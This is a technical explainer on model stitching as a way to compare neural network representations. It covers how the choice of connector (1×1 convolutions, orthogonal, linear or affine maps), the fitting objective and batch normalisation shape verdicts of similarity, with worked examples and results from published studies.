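# Stitching connectors: how the allowed transformation shapes verdicts of similarity between neural networks

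## What a connector is and how a similarity verdict is read from it

Model stitching compares the internal representations of two trained neural networks. A researcher cuts both networks at some depth, joins the first part of one to the last part of the other through a small trainable map, and measures how well the hybrid performs its task. If it does about as well as the network that supplied the last part, the researcher counts the representations as compatible at the cut. "Connector" here means the trainable map, which papers call a stitching layer, a stitch or a stitcher.

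Two equally accurate networks may compute much the same intermediate quantities or quite different ones. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) describes two extremes: a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every training run ends with its own incompatible internals, and an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks arrive at roughly the same ones. Stitching is a way to test which is closer to the truth, although the result depends heavily on the connector.

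### Cutting a network in two

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the one it receives and passes the new list on. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, one per neuron. For $n$ inputs, the activations of a layer with $p$ neurons form a table with $n$ rows and $p$ columns. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines this table as the layer's representation.

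A network with $m$ layers is $f = f_m \circ \cdots \circ f_1$, where $f_1$ acts first. A cut after layer $i$ splits the network into $f_{\le i}$, which turns an input into activations, and $f_{>i}$, which turns those activations into the final output. Applying $f_{\le i}$ and then $f_{>i}$ gives the original network.

Now take a second trained network $g$ and cut it after layer $j$. The stitched network is

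$$h = g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}.$$

Here $f_{\le i}$ is the source, $g_{>j}$ is the receiver and $T$ is the connector. The terms source and receiver come from Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They call the activations that the receiver normally gets from its own early layers, $g_{\le j}(x)$, the target representation. Training adjusts only $T$, while the source and receiver stay frozen. The freezing is essential because a receiver with trainable weights can learn the task from almost anything. When Bansal and colleagues let the receiver's weights change too, the procedure could fail to distinguish a trained source from a random one.

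### Why the halves do not fit without a connector

Suppose a layer of $g$ has two neurons, the first active for cats and the second for dogs, and the next layer computes a cat score as the first minus the second. A photograph of a cat produces activations (3, 0) and a score of 3. Let $f$ be a copy of $g$ with the two neurons swapped, along with all their connections. The two networks compute the same function, but in $f$ the photograph produces (0, 3), which the upper half of $g$ turns into a score of −3. A connector that swaps the two coordinates back fully repairs the hybrid. Training does not tie a feature to a particular position in the layer, so separately trained networks will almost never have their neurons in the same order.

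Real networks differ in more than order, and joining them directly fails just as badly. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) ran the first stitching experiments in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, using AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, as the receiver. Without a connector, the hybrids ranked the wrong class first on more than 99% of ImageNet validation images, against 43% for the intact AlexNet. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, measured the same failure using cross-entropy, a loss that grows when a network is confident and wrong. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, their hybrids without a connector averaged 6.99 for a ten-layer network and 4.69 for a ResNet-20. Both averages are worse than $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, the loss from giving all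 ten classes equal probability with no information about the image.

### From a stitched network to a number

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a loss, lower for better predictions, and let $\mathcal{S}$ be the connector family, the set of maps from which the connector may come. Adapted to the notation above, the stitching penalty of Bansal and colleagues is

$$\text{penalty} = \inf_{T \in \mathcal{S}} \mathcal{L}(g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}) - \mathcal{L}(g),$$

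that is, the smallest loss that any connector in the family can achieve, minus the loss of the receiver's original network. They fit the connector on the training set and compute the penalty on the test set. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the error rate, the penalty comes out in percentage points. A penalty of 3 then has a direct meaning: replacing the early layers of $g$ with those of $f$ costs three points of accuracy.

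The penalty can also be negative. Bansal and colleagues stitched early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, and the hybrid outperformed the second network. (Their paper says a representation is at least as good as the original when the penalty is "non-negative", which must be a sign error.) The measure is also asymmetric, since a good stitch from $f$ into $g$ does not guarantee one from $g$ into $f$.

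Adding maps to $\mathcal{S}$ can lower the smallest achievable loss but never raise it, so a penalty can be interpreted only when the family is specified. The formula refers to the best connector in that family, which gradient descent may not find. Csiszárik and colleagues therefore note that their measured performance is a lower bound. A small penalty proves that a good connector exists, but a large one may mean either that the representations are incompatible or that training failed to find a good connector.

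The other common score is relative accuracy, the accuracy of the stitched network divided by that of the receiver's original network:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{acc}(g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i})}{\text{acc}(g)}.$$

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses this ratio to measure similarity in one direction. Both scores can be calculated from the experiments of Lenc and Vedaldi, who used AlexNet as the receiver (57% accuracy when intact). They fitted connectors from two sources, one trained on the same ImageNet data and the other on Places, a collection of scene photographs. Their published error rates convert as follows.

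| Cut after convolutional layer | ImageNet source: penalty (points) | ImageNet source: relative accuracy | Places source: penalty (points) | Places source: relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.95 | 4 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.95 | 7 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.95 | 11 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.88 | 22 | 0.61 |

The first layers are interchangeable regardless of what the source was trained on, and the gap between the two sources widens with depth. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers represent images in a generic way and later layers become specific to the task.

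Relative accuracy depends on the starting accuracy of the receiver's network, as well as on how many points the hybrid loses. A loss of seven points gives 0.88 if the network started at 57%, but 0.93 if it started at 95%. A hybrid that guesses at random also scores above zero, at about 0.11 on ten equally common classes when the receiver's network has 95% accuracy.

Turning either score into a verdict requires a threshold, and the literature has no agreed one. Almudévar and Ortega count functional similarity as high when relative accuracy exceeds 0.95. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, call two models stitchable if the drop in accuracy is negligible or limited, and put the typical drop in earlier work at around 0–10%. The middle rows of the table show how much the verdict depends on the threshold. The ImageNet source passes comfortably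 if a 10% drop is acceptable, but it is so close to the 0.95 threshold that rounding in the published error rates determines whether it passes.

### Compatible under which conditions

"Compatible" is therefore shorthand for "compatible under a given connector family, fitting objective, dataset and threshold."

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2025) compares three common objectives for fitting a connector. Task-loss matching trains the connector by gradient descent so that the stitched network predicts the correct labels. Soft-label matching trains it so that the stitched network reproduces the output probabilities of the receiver's original network. Direct matching uses no labels and makes the connector's output as close as possible to the target representation, which can be solved in closed form for some connector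 families.

How a connector is trained can reverse the verdict. Mai and colleagues studied vision foundation models, which are large image networks pre-trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. They joined DINOv2, as source, to SigLIP2, as receiver, after layer 2 of 24 and tested the hybrid on a demanding image-classification dataset. Task-loss matching from a random start gave 25.1% accuracy. When they first trained the same kind of connector to reproduce the receiver's final features, and then trained it on the labels, accuracy rose to 51.7%. SigLIP2 alone, with a linear classifier, reached 53.5%. The relative accuracies are therefore 0.47 and 0.97, although the networks, cut, connector family and dataset were the same. Someone who saw only the first result would have wrongly concluded that the representations were incompatible.

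A low penalty can also mislead. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers. The stitching succeeded even when they replaced a source's activations with clustered random noise. A low penalty therefore shows only that some map in the family turns the source's activations into numbers from which the receiver gets the right answers on this data, not that the two networks represent the same information.

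Bansal and colleagues had considered a related risk, that a powerful connector might learn the task by itself. As a control, they stitched an untrained, randomly initialised network into a trained one and found a high penalty, especially at deep cuts. This control does not resolve the objection from Smith and colleagues, because noise that already falls into clusters gives a simple connector groups to send to the right places, and the deep layers of an untrained network probably have much less of that structure.

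### Functional and representational similarity

Stitching measures functional similarity, meaning whether one network's later layers can use the other network's representation. Measures of representational similarity instead compare the geometry of the activations, without running either network's later layers. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues uses "functional" more broadly, for any comparison of networks' outputs.

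The representational measure that stitching papers most often use for contrast is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which computes how similar every pair of inputs is within each representation and then scores, from 0 to 1, how well the two sets of pairwise similarities agree. In its usual linear form, for activation tables $X$ and $Y$ with the mean of each column subtracted,

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F},$$

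where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

CKA and stitching can disagree. Appending a thousand columns of random numbers to a representation, as Bansal and colleagues suggest, lowers CKA, but a connector can discard the new columns. Csiszárik and colleagues deliberately produced a disagreement by self-stitching, which joins a network to itself through a connector. They started with a connector that changed nothing, then trained it to lower the CKA between its output and the original activations while keeping the network's predictions right. CKA fell below 0.7 with accuracy essentially unchanged, whereas ordinary stitches between separately trained networks of a similar design had an average CKA of 0.92.

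The larger comparison by Almudévar and Ortega suggests that geometric agreement is sufficient for functional agreement but not necessary. Across 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, they measured the share of variation in one representation that a connector could reproduce from the other. As that share approached 1, so did the probability of a relative accuracy above 0.95. Many pairs with low shares also exceeded 0.95, which makes sense because a receiver needs only the information relevant to its task.

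A high similarity score is sufficient for stitching to work only if the score and the connector allow the same transformations. A representation and its rotated copy have a CKA of 1, because rotation does not change the similarities between inputs. But a connector that can only reorder neurons will generally fail to join them.

### Where the test came from

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching to ask whether differently trained image networks capture the same visual information, and called the stitched networks "Franken-CNNs". In 2021 two groups independently made it a general test of similarity. Bansal and colleagues stitched networks that differed only in their random initialisation and found that this lowered accuracy by at most about three points, which they took as evidence for the Anna Karenina picture. Csiszárik and colleagues came close to the original accuracy on ResNet-20 with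 a single affine connector (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector). More recent work makes that evidence look weaker. Balogh and Jelasity found that task-loss matching often rates a layer as more similar to another layer of the same network than to itself, which is a serious flaw in a similarity measure.

Readers can apply a different threshold to a paper's published accuracies, but they cannot undo the other choices, which are built into the connector. The first is the family of allowed transformations, which sets which differences between the source and target representations count as a mere change of coordinates. For example, a rotation counts as a change of coordinates if the connector can be any rotation, but not if it can only be a permutation. The objective then selects one member of the family, and the data determine the inputs on which that member has to work.

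## 1×1 convolutions and token-wise layers as connectors

Most stitching experiments on image networks use a 1×1 convolution as the connector. Experiments on transformers use its counterpart, a linear layer that acts on one token at a time. Papers often describe both as affine maps, which is accurate at a single position. But an affine map on the whole representation could also combine information across positions, and some verdicts of similarity depend on this difference.

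### One matrix for every position

A convolutional layer outputs a grid of $h \times w$ positions with $c$ numbers at each. Each of the $c$ channels holds the responses of one learned filter, such as a detector of vertical edges, across the whole image. Let $a_{uv}$ be the row of $c_1$ numbers at position $(u,v)$ in the source. A 1×1 convolution computes

$$z_{uv} = a_{uv} M + b,$$

where $M$ is a $c_1 \times c_2$ matrix and the bias $b$ is a row of $c_2$ constants. Neither has a position index, because the layer uses the same $M$ and $b$ everywhere.

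Suppose there are two channels, with

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = (0, 1).$$

A position with activations (3, 1) becomes (2, 3), and a position with (0, 2) becomes (−2, 5). Swapping the activations at these two positions also swaps their outputs, and no choice of $M$ and $b$ can undo the swap. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the 1×1 convolution as computing only across channels, so it cannot recognise patterns among neighbouring positions as a larger filter can. The book also implements the layer as a fully connected one by reshaping the grid into a list of positions.

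A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a vector, called a token. It usually adds a class token, which the classifier uses to make its prediction. Balogh and Jelasity apply the same affine map to every token, so the formula above still holds with a token index in place of $(u,v)$. Bansal and colleagues use a single 768×768 matrix for their transformer. They apply it to the class token as well as the patch tokens, although the class token has a different role in the network.

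### From n images to n·h·w rows

Sharing the matrix makes the connector much easier to fit. For direct matching, Csiszárik and colleagues reshape the activations of $n$ images into a table with $nhw$ rows and $c$ columns, so that each position in each image becomes one example. With $A$ for the source's table and $B$ for the target's, the problem is

$$\min_{M,\,b} \; \lVert A M + \mathbf{1} b - B \rVert_F^2,$$

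where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. They handle the bias by appending that column to $A$, after which ordinary least squares gives $M$ and $b$ together.

For a layer with 512 channels on a 4×4 grid, the shared map has $512 \times 512 + 512 = 262{,}656$ parameters. An unrestricted affine map would treat the representation as one list of $4 \times 4 \times 512 = 8{,}192$ numbers and need $8{,}192^2 + 8{,}192$ parameters, about 67 million. Written as an $8{,}192 \times 8{,}192$ matrix, the shared map has sixteen identical copies of $M$ down the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

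Balogh and Jelasity fit their direct-matching connectors on 100 images. At this layer, that gives 1,600 rows for the 513 unknowns per output channel, which is enough to determine them, although rows from the same image are not independent. The unrestricted map would have only 100 rows for 8,193 unknowns per output. It could generally fit any target on those images exactly, even random numbers, so a perfect fit would not be evidence of similarity.

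The table gives the counts for a ResNet-18 in its common CIFAR-10 layout, with equal channel numbers on both sides of the connector.

| Grid and channels | Shared affine map (1×1) | 3×3 convolution | Unrestricted affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32, 64 | 4,160 | 36,928 | 4.3 billion |
| 16×16, 128 | 16,512 | 147,584 | 1.1 billion |
| 8×8, 256 | 65,792 | 590,080 | 268 million |
| 4×4, 512 | 262,656 | 2,359,808 | 67 million |

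Lenc and Vedaldi ran into this problem in 2015 on a related task, predicting how an image's features change when the image is rotated or rescaled. Their features were histograms of edge directions on a small grid. An unrestricted least-squares map with about a million parameters, fitted on 1,000 images, overfitted badly and failed to recover even the 180° rotation, which has an exact solution. When they let each output depend only on a small neighbourhood of positions, plain least squares did nearly as well as their best method.

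### What sharing rules out

Multiplying the table $A$ from the right mixes its channels, while multiplying it from the left mixes its positions. A 1×1 or token-wise connector only multiplies from the right, so it cannot move information between positions or tokens, or mix channels differently at different positions. Two representations that differ in either of these ways may contain the same information and still fail the test.

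Bansal and colleagues consider it an advantage that a 1×1 connector cannot move information between positions. Shuffling the positions of a representation destroys its spatial structure, but CKA computed on the flattened activations does not change, because the shuffle is an orthogonal transformation of them. A 1×1 connector cannot undo the shuffle, so stitching can detect the damage. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) makes a similar argument about distances between representations, since measures that ignore the grid treat very different spatial patterns as identical. It offers a compromise that allows rotations across channels but only shifts of the whole grid across space. Two networks then count as alike if their patterns differ only by a shift of a few positions, but not if one network's positions are scrambled.

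How much a spatial rearrangement of features hurts accuracy depends on the receiving network. Lenc and Vedaldi fed AlexNet upside-down images, which raised its error from 43% to 75%. They then inserted a layer that moved each position to its mirrored place before applying linear filters. This brought the error back to 43% when inserted after the first convolutional layer, and to 51% after the fifth. The information had survived the flip, but recovering it took a map that moves positions. Left–right flips gave only 44% error without the extra layer, because AlexNet was already almost insensitive to them. At the extreme, a ResNet averages over all positions just before classifying, so shuffling the source's positions at a cut right before that average would not affect accuracy, although direct matching at the same cut would give a large distance.

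The restriction probably matters little for two convolutional networks trained on upright images, because their filters are shared across positions and training has little opportunity to put the same feature in different places. Transformers can differ more in where they put information, since attention moves it between tokens. One network might gather evidence in the class token several layers before another does. A token-wise connector cannot make that transfer, but the receiver's remaining attention layers may, if enough of them come after the cut. Connectors that mix tokens belong with the more powerful families discussed later.

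### Staying within the architecture

Bansal and colleagues chose the 1×1 convolution for a different reason. They wanted the stitched network to have the same architecture as the receiver's original network, so that the connector would add only computations that the original could have performed. A 1×1 connector meets this condition because it is linear and can be merged into the next convolution. If the connector multiplies the activations by a matrix $M$, and the next convolution multiplies those at offset $\delta$ by $W_\delta$, then a single convolution with matrices $M W_\delta$ gives the same result, apart from a small effect of the bias at the image's edge. Merging a 3×3 connector with a 3×3 convolution would instead give a 5×5 convolution, which a ResNet does not normally contain at that point.

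The argument is exact for a plain chain of convolutions but only approximate for ResNets. Most ResNet blocks have a skip connection that adds the block's input, unchanged, to its output. A connector placed before such a block also changes the input carried by the skip connection, and the next convolution cannot absorb that change. The stitched network is therefore a ResNet with one additional matrix, which is a modest extension.

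Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the small kernel limited the connector. They stitched two ResNet-18s, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initialisations, with kernels of width 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. They plotted the test errors and described the effect of kernel size as minimal, although the widest connector has 81 times as many weights as the narrowest. On a 4×4 grid, even a 7×7 kernel reaches every position from every other.

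This is good evidence that such pairs do not need a connector that moves information between spatial positions. It is weaker support for the 1×1 convolution in general, because the two ResNets already stitch well with a 1×1 kernel, which leaves a larger one almost no room to improve. A more informative test would take pairs that stitch poorly with a 1×1 connector, such as networks with different architectures or training data, and check whether they stitch well with a 3×3 connector.

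### Bias and batch normalisation

The bias accounts for only 512 of the 262,656 parameters in the example above, but without it the connector must map a zero input to a zero output and has no direct way to correct a channel whose average is 0 in the source and 5 in the target. Both Athanasiadis et al. and Csiszárik et al. include a bias in their 1×1 connectors.

Bansal and colleagues add batch normalisation on both sides of the convolution. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately:

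$$\text{BN}(a) = \gamma \, \frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. During training the layer uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images. At test time it uses stored running averages, which makes it a fixed affine map. *Learning the Space of Deep Models* (2022) relies on this to rewrite the layer as a 1×1 convolution and merge it with the convolution before it. The whole connector is also affine, because it reduces to $a \, D_1 M D_2$ plus a constant, where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal matrices. Bansal and colleagues can therefore say that the extra layers only help optimisation and leave the connector's capacity unchanged.

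Easier optimisation can still change the measured penalty. *Stitching for Neuroevolution* (2024), which recombines parts of trained networks, reports that training a connector on the task was prone to fail when the two layers' activations had very different means and variances. Batch normalisation removes much of that mismatch at the start, so a 1×1 convolution without it might fail on a pair of layers that the normalised version joins, even though both connectors can represent the same maps.

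The claim about capacity holds only if the family already contains all affine maps. When the connector has to be a rotation or a permutation, adding batch normalisation next to it gives every channel a free scale, so the combined map is no longer a rotation or permutation. A researcher testing a restricted family has to leave batch normalisation out or count it as part of the family.

Papers also differ on whether "frozen" covers the running batch statistics in the two half-networks. Athanasiadis and colleagues froze the weights in their ordinary stitching experiments but let the statistics of both halves update. They froze the statistics too when fitting on artificial images, which were built to produce the same activations in the source as real images, because errors could otherwise accumulate in layers where the activations did not match. Updating the statistics makes the test more lenient,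 because every normalisation layer in the receiver recentres and rescales the activations coming from the connector. The receiver therefore partly adapts to the source, which makes the effective connector larger than the 1×1 convolution alone.

The effect may not be small. *Network of Theseus (like the ship)* (2025) replaces parts of a trained network with modules of another architecture, which it trains to match the original representations. Recalibrating batch normalisation during the matching harmed later performance, so the method freezes the statistics first and recalibrates them afterwards. Separating the two steps changed performance significantly. Although the method is for building networks rather than testing similarity, this result is a reason to report how a stitching experiment treated its statistics.

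### Connectors for layers of different shapes

A 1×1 convolution can connect layers with different channel counts because $M$ can be rectangular, but it doesn't change the grid size. When the grid sizes differ, the connector needs a second part to resize the grid, and researchers have used several methods for this.

Balogh and Jelasity resized each channel by bilinear interpolation, which computes new values as weighted averages of neighbouring ones, and then applied the 1×1 convolution. Csiszárik and colleagues shrank the grid by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block. They considered it questionable to enlarge a grid without additional information, so they stitched only from larger grids to smaller ones. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues wanted to compare every residual block with every other across 16 small ResNets, or 256 ordered pairs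 of networks. To shrink a grid, they used a strided convolution, a filter that moves in steps as wide as itself and has a separate learned matrix for each position in the block. To enlarge one, they repeated each value to fill a square and then applied a 1×1 convolution.

These methods preserve different information. In this example, the source has an 8×8 grid with 256 channels and the target has a 4×4 grid with 512. The last two columns show what happens to one channel in a 2×2 block before any mixing with other channels.

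| Connector | Parameters | Block (4, 0, 0, 0) | Block (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear resizing, then 1×1 (Balogh and Jelasity) | 131,584 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-pooling, then 1×1 (Csiszárik and colleagues) | 131,584 | 4 | 1 |
| Strided 2×2 convolution (Hernandez and colleagues) | 524,800 | $4w_1$ | $w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4$ |

Under the usual convention, halving a grid by bilinear interpolation averages each 2×2 block, so a strong response at one position gives the same result as a weak response at all four. Max-pooling separates the two cases but loses the location of the peak. The strided convolution learns its weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ and can keep whichever distinction the receiver uses, so it moves information between positions within each block. When a grid is enlarged by copying, all four copies of a position go through the same matrix and remain equal, so the connector cannot add detail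 finer than the source's grid.

A chart of similarity between all pairs of layers therefore mixes connector families. Hernandez and colleagues use a 1×1 convolution between layers with equal grids, and larger filters or copied values between layers with different grids. Their main result, high accuracy when a late layer feeds a much earlier one, comes partly from connectors that copy values. Like Bansal and colleagues, they ran a control with untrained networks. Accuracy was low for most pairs, but some stitches from an early layer of an untrained source into an early layer of a trained receiver scored well. They attribute this to the connector undoing the few random layers before it.

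Joining a convolutional network to a transformer also requires flattening the grid, so that each position becomes a token. *ReStNet* (2025), which assembles networks for small devices, does this after applying a two-dimensional convolution. With a 1×1 kernel, the convolution would again be one matrix shared across positions. The grid has no counterpart to the class token, however, and whatever the experimenter supplies in its place becomes part of the connector.

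## Orthogonal, linear and affine connectors

A 1×1 or token-wise connector applies the same matrix and bias at every position. In the connectors described so far, both could take any values. Restricting the matrix makes the test stricter. If the matrix can only rotate or reflect, two representations count as similar only when their activations have the same shape. An unrestricted matrix also allows stretching and skewing, and it can drop anything in the source that the target lacks.

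### Four nested families

Let $a$ be the row of activations at one position, and suppose the source and target both have $p$ channels. Each of the four standard families below contains the one above it.

| Family | Connector | Free parameters for 512 channels | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $aQ$, with $Q^\top Q = I$ | 130,816 | rotations and reflections |
| Orthogonal with scale | $s\,aQ$, with $s > 0$ | 130,817 | one change of overall size |
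| Linear | $aM$, any $M$ | 262,144 | unequal stretching |
| Affine | $aM + b$ | 262,656 | a shift of the origin |

The first count comes from building $Q$ column by column. The first column must have length 1, which leaves 511 free numbers. The second must also be perpendicular to the first, which leaves 510, and so on down to zero. These add up to $512 \times 511 / 2 = 130{,}816$.

An orthogonal connector therefore has about half the parameters of an affine one, but the practical difference is larger than the parameter counts imply. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition $M = U S V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $S$ is diagonal with no negative entries. A linear connector is thus a rotation, a stretch along each axis and a second rotation (with reflections allowed), and the parameters of these three steps add up to those of the full matrix: $130{,}816 + 512 + 130{,}816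 = 262{,}144$. If all the stretch factors are equal, the two rotations merge into one and the map is orthogonal with scale. A linear connector differs from that family only in that it can stretch some directions more than others.

An orthogonal matrix is square, so it can only connect layers of the same width. For layers of different widths, *Generalized Shape Metrics* suggests padding the narrower representation with columns of zeros, or reducing both to the same number of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most.

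### Solving for the best map

Direct matching looks for the map that brings the source's activation table $A$ closest to the target's table $B$. Assume for now that every column has mean zero. For an orthogonal map,

$$\lVert AQ - B \rVert_F^2 = \lVert A \rVert_F^2 + \lVert B \rVert_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top A^\top B),$$

because rotating $A$ does not change its size. Minimising the distance means maximising the last term. Write the singular value decomposition $A^\top B = U \Sigma V^\top$, with singular values $\sigma_i \ge 0$. The trace becomes $\sum_i \sigma_i z_{ii}$, where $Z = V^\top Q^\top U$. This $Z$ is itself orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity. That gives

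$$Q = UV^\top, \qquad \min_Q \lVert AQ - B \rVert_F^2 = \lVert A \rVert_F^2 + \lVert B \rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert A^\top B \rVert_*,$$

where the nuclear norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_*$ is the sum of the singular values. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. If a uniform scale is allowed too, $Q$ stays the same and the best scale is $s = \lVert A^\top B \rVert_* / \lVert A \rVert_F^2$.

For an unrestricted linear map, the least-squares solution is $M = A^{+}B$, where $A^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$. When the columns of $A$ are linearly independent, this equals $(A^\top A)^{-1} A^\top B$. Csiszárik and colleagues use both closed forms as direct-matching connectors.

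The Procrustes and least-squares solutions both start from $A^\top B$, which describes how source and target neurons vary together. Procrustes keeps only the rotation in this matrix and discards the singular values. Least squares uses the whole matrix and divides it by the source's covariance, which corrects for any stretching in the source but magnifies errors in directions where the source barely varies.

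### A worked example

Take two neurons and four inputs. The rows of $A$ are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). To make $B$, stretch $A$ by 3 along the first axis and by 1 along the second, then rotate the result by 45°. The rows of $B$ are (2.12, 2.12), (−0.71, 0.71), (−2.12, −2.12) and (0.71, −0.71). Its total variation is $\lVert B \rVert_F^2 = 20$, and the score for a map $T$ is the explained variance

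$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\lVert AT - B \rVert_F^2}{\lVert B \rVert_F^2}.$$

Here $A^\top B$ has singular values 6 and 2, so its nuclear norm is 8. The best orthogonal map leaves a squared error of $4 + 20 - 16 = 8$. The next section covers the two permutation families in the table.

| Family | Best map | Squared error | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | leave the order as it is | 12.69 | 0.37 |
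| Permutation, each neuron with its own positive scale | same order, scales 2.12 and 0.71 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Orthogonal | rotate by 45° | 8 | 0.60 |
| Orthogonal with scale | rotate by 45°, double | 4 | 0.80 |
| Linear | stretch by 3 and 1, rotate by 45° | 0 | 1.00 |

The orthogonal map gives every activation the right direction, but two of the four have length 1 where the target has length 3. Doubling all the lengths leaves every point off by 1. Fitting all four exactly requires stretching some directions more than others.

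In this table, the orthogonal family fits $B$ better than permutations with separate scales, but the order could have been reversed because neither family contains the other. Without the 45° rotation, permutations with separate scales would fit $B$ exactly, while the orthogonal family would still score 0.60.

How much these differences matter depends on the receiver. If it uses only which of the four directions an activation points in, the orthogonal connector is good enough despite its score of 0.60. But if the receiver has a neuron that fires when the activation along the long axis exceeds 2.5, only the linear connector makes it fire, because it delivers 3, while the scaled one delivers 2 and the orthogonal one delivers 1.

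### What the bias buys

Adding the constant row (1, 2) to every row of $B$ creates an offset that no linear map can produce, even in part, because the columns of $A$ average zero and so the columns of $AM$ do too for any $M$. The best linear map is the same as before, but it now misses each of the four rows by (1, 2), for a squared error of $4 \times 5 = 20$. The variation of $B$ around its new mean is also 20, so the linear map's explained variance drops from 1.00 to 0. The orthogonal map's drops from 0.60 to −0.40. An affine map with $b = (1, 2)$ recovers 1.00.

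The best bias is always the target's mean minus the mapped mean of the source. Subtracting the column means from both tables before fitting has the same effect as fitting a bias, and it also works for orthogonal maps. Papers do not always separate the bias from the choice of matrix. In the stitching experiments of Almudévar and Ortega, the affine connectors have a bias and the two orthogonal kinds do not, so any advantage of the affine connectors could come from stretching, shifting or both.

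### Larger families score at least as high, at the exact optimum

In the example, a family never scored below one that it contains, for the same reason that a larger family cannot raise the stitching penalty. If $\mathcal{V} \subseteq \mathcal{W}$, every connector in $\mathcal{V}$ is also available in $\mathcal{W}$, so for any error $E(T)$ that depends on the connector,

$$\inf_{T \in \mathcal{W}} E(T) \le \inf_{T \in \mathcal{V}} E(T).$$

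Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of this infimum to the target's variance. The target's variance does not depend on the family, so the larger family's score is at least as high. Almudévar and Ortega prove the result for a two-way score, which takes the lower of the scores in the two directions. The result holds for this score because enlarging the family cannot lower the score in either direction.

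The argument needs the same error, measured on the same data and minimised exactly. Published comparisons often fail one of these conditions.

The largest departures come from fitting a connector on one set of inputs and testing it on another. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) compared map families on pretrained image and text encoders. They trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output and fed it activations translated from a different encoder. They fitted each map on "anchors", inputs that both encoders had processed. These are some of their mean test accuracies.

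| Dataset | Classifier with its own encoder | Affine (gradient descent) | Linear (least squares) | Orthogonal (Procrustes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The orthogonal maps beat the linear ones on all nine datasets in the comparison, although every orthogonal map is also linear. The linear maps probably overfit. There were about as many anchors as dimensions, so least squares had roughly one equation per unknown and could fit the noise in the anchors.

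A variant in the same study supports this explanation. Maiorca and colleagues took the least-squares matrix and set all its stretch factors to 1, which leaves an orthogonal matrix. With every activation vector first scaled to length 1, this change raised accuracy from 0.61 to 0.90 on MNIST and from 0.44 to 0.74 on TREC. The fitted matrix therefore contained a good rotation, but its stretching lowered accuracy.

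The affine column shows the effect of the fitting method. For the results in the table, Maiorca and colleagues standardised each neuron to mean 0 and variance 1 on the anchors. This makes the least-squares bias zero, so the affine and linear families have the same least-squares solution. Yet the affine maps did better than the linear ones on every dataset, probably because gradient descent stopped short of that solution and so avoided some of its overfitting.

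Regularisation can disturb the order in either direction. A penalty on large weights can shrink a linear map until it fits worse than an orthogonal one, whereas a soft constraint lets a connector leave the family it is supposed to represent. For 1×1 convolutions, Almudévar and Ortega add $0.1 \, \lVert Q^\top Q - I \rVert_F^2$ to the objective instead of enforcing orthogonality exactly. In the worked example, with squared error averaged over the eight entries of $B$, this penalty gives a map that stretches the long axis by 1.5 and explains 0.775 of the variance, compared with 0.60 for an exactly orthogonal map.

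Accuracy can also improve while the least-squares error grows, even on the same data. Csiszárik and colleagues started a connector from the least-squares solution and then trained it on the receiver's outputs. As the stitched network's loss fell, so did the explained variance, which could not rise because no linear map explains more variance than the least-squares solution. The closest linear map was therefore not the one the receiver could use best.

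### Stitching loss as usable information

One could define similarity without a connector family by calling two representations equivalent for a task if they carry the same information about the labels. This definition would count a representation as equal to a thoroughly scrambled copy that the receiver cannot use, because mutual information, the standard measure, does not change under any invertible transformation, however complicated.

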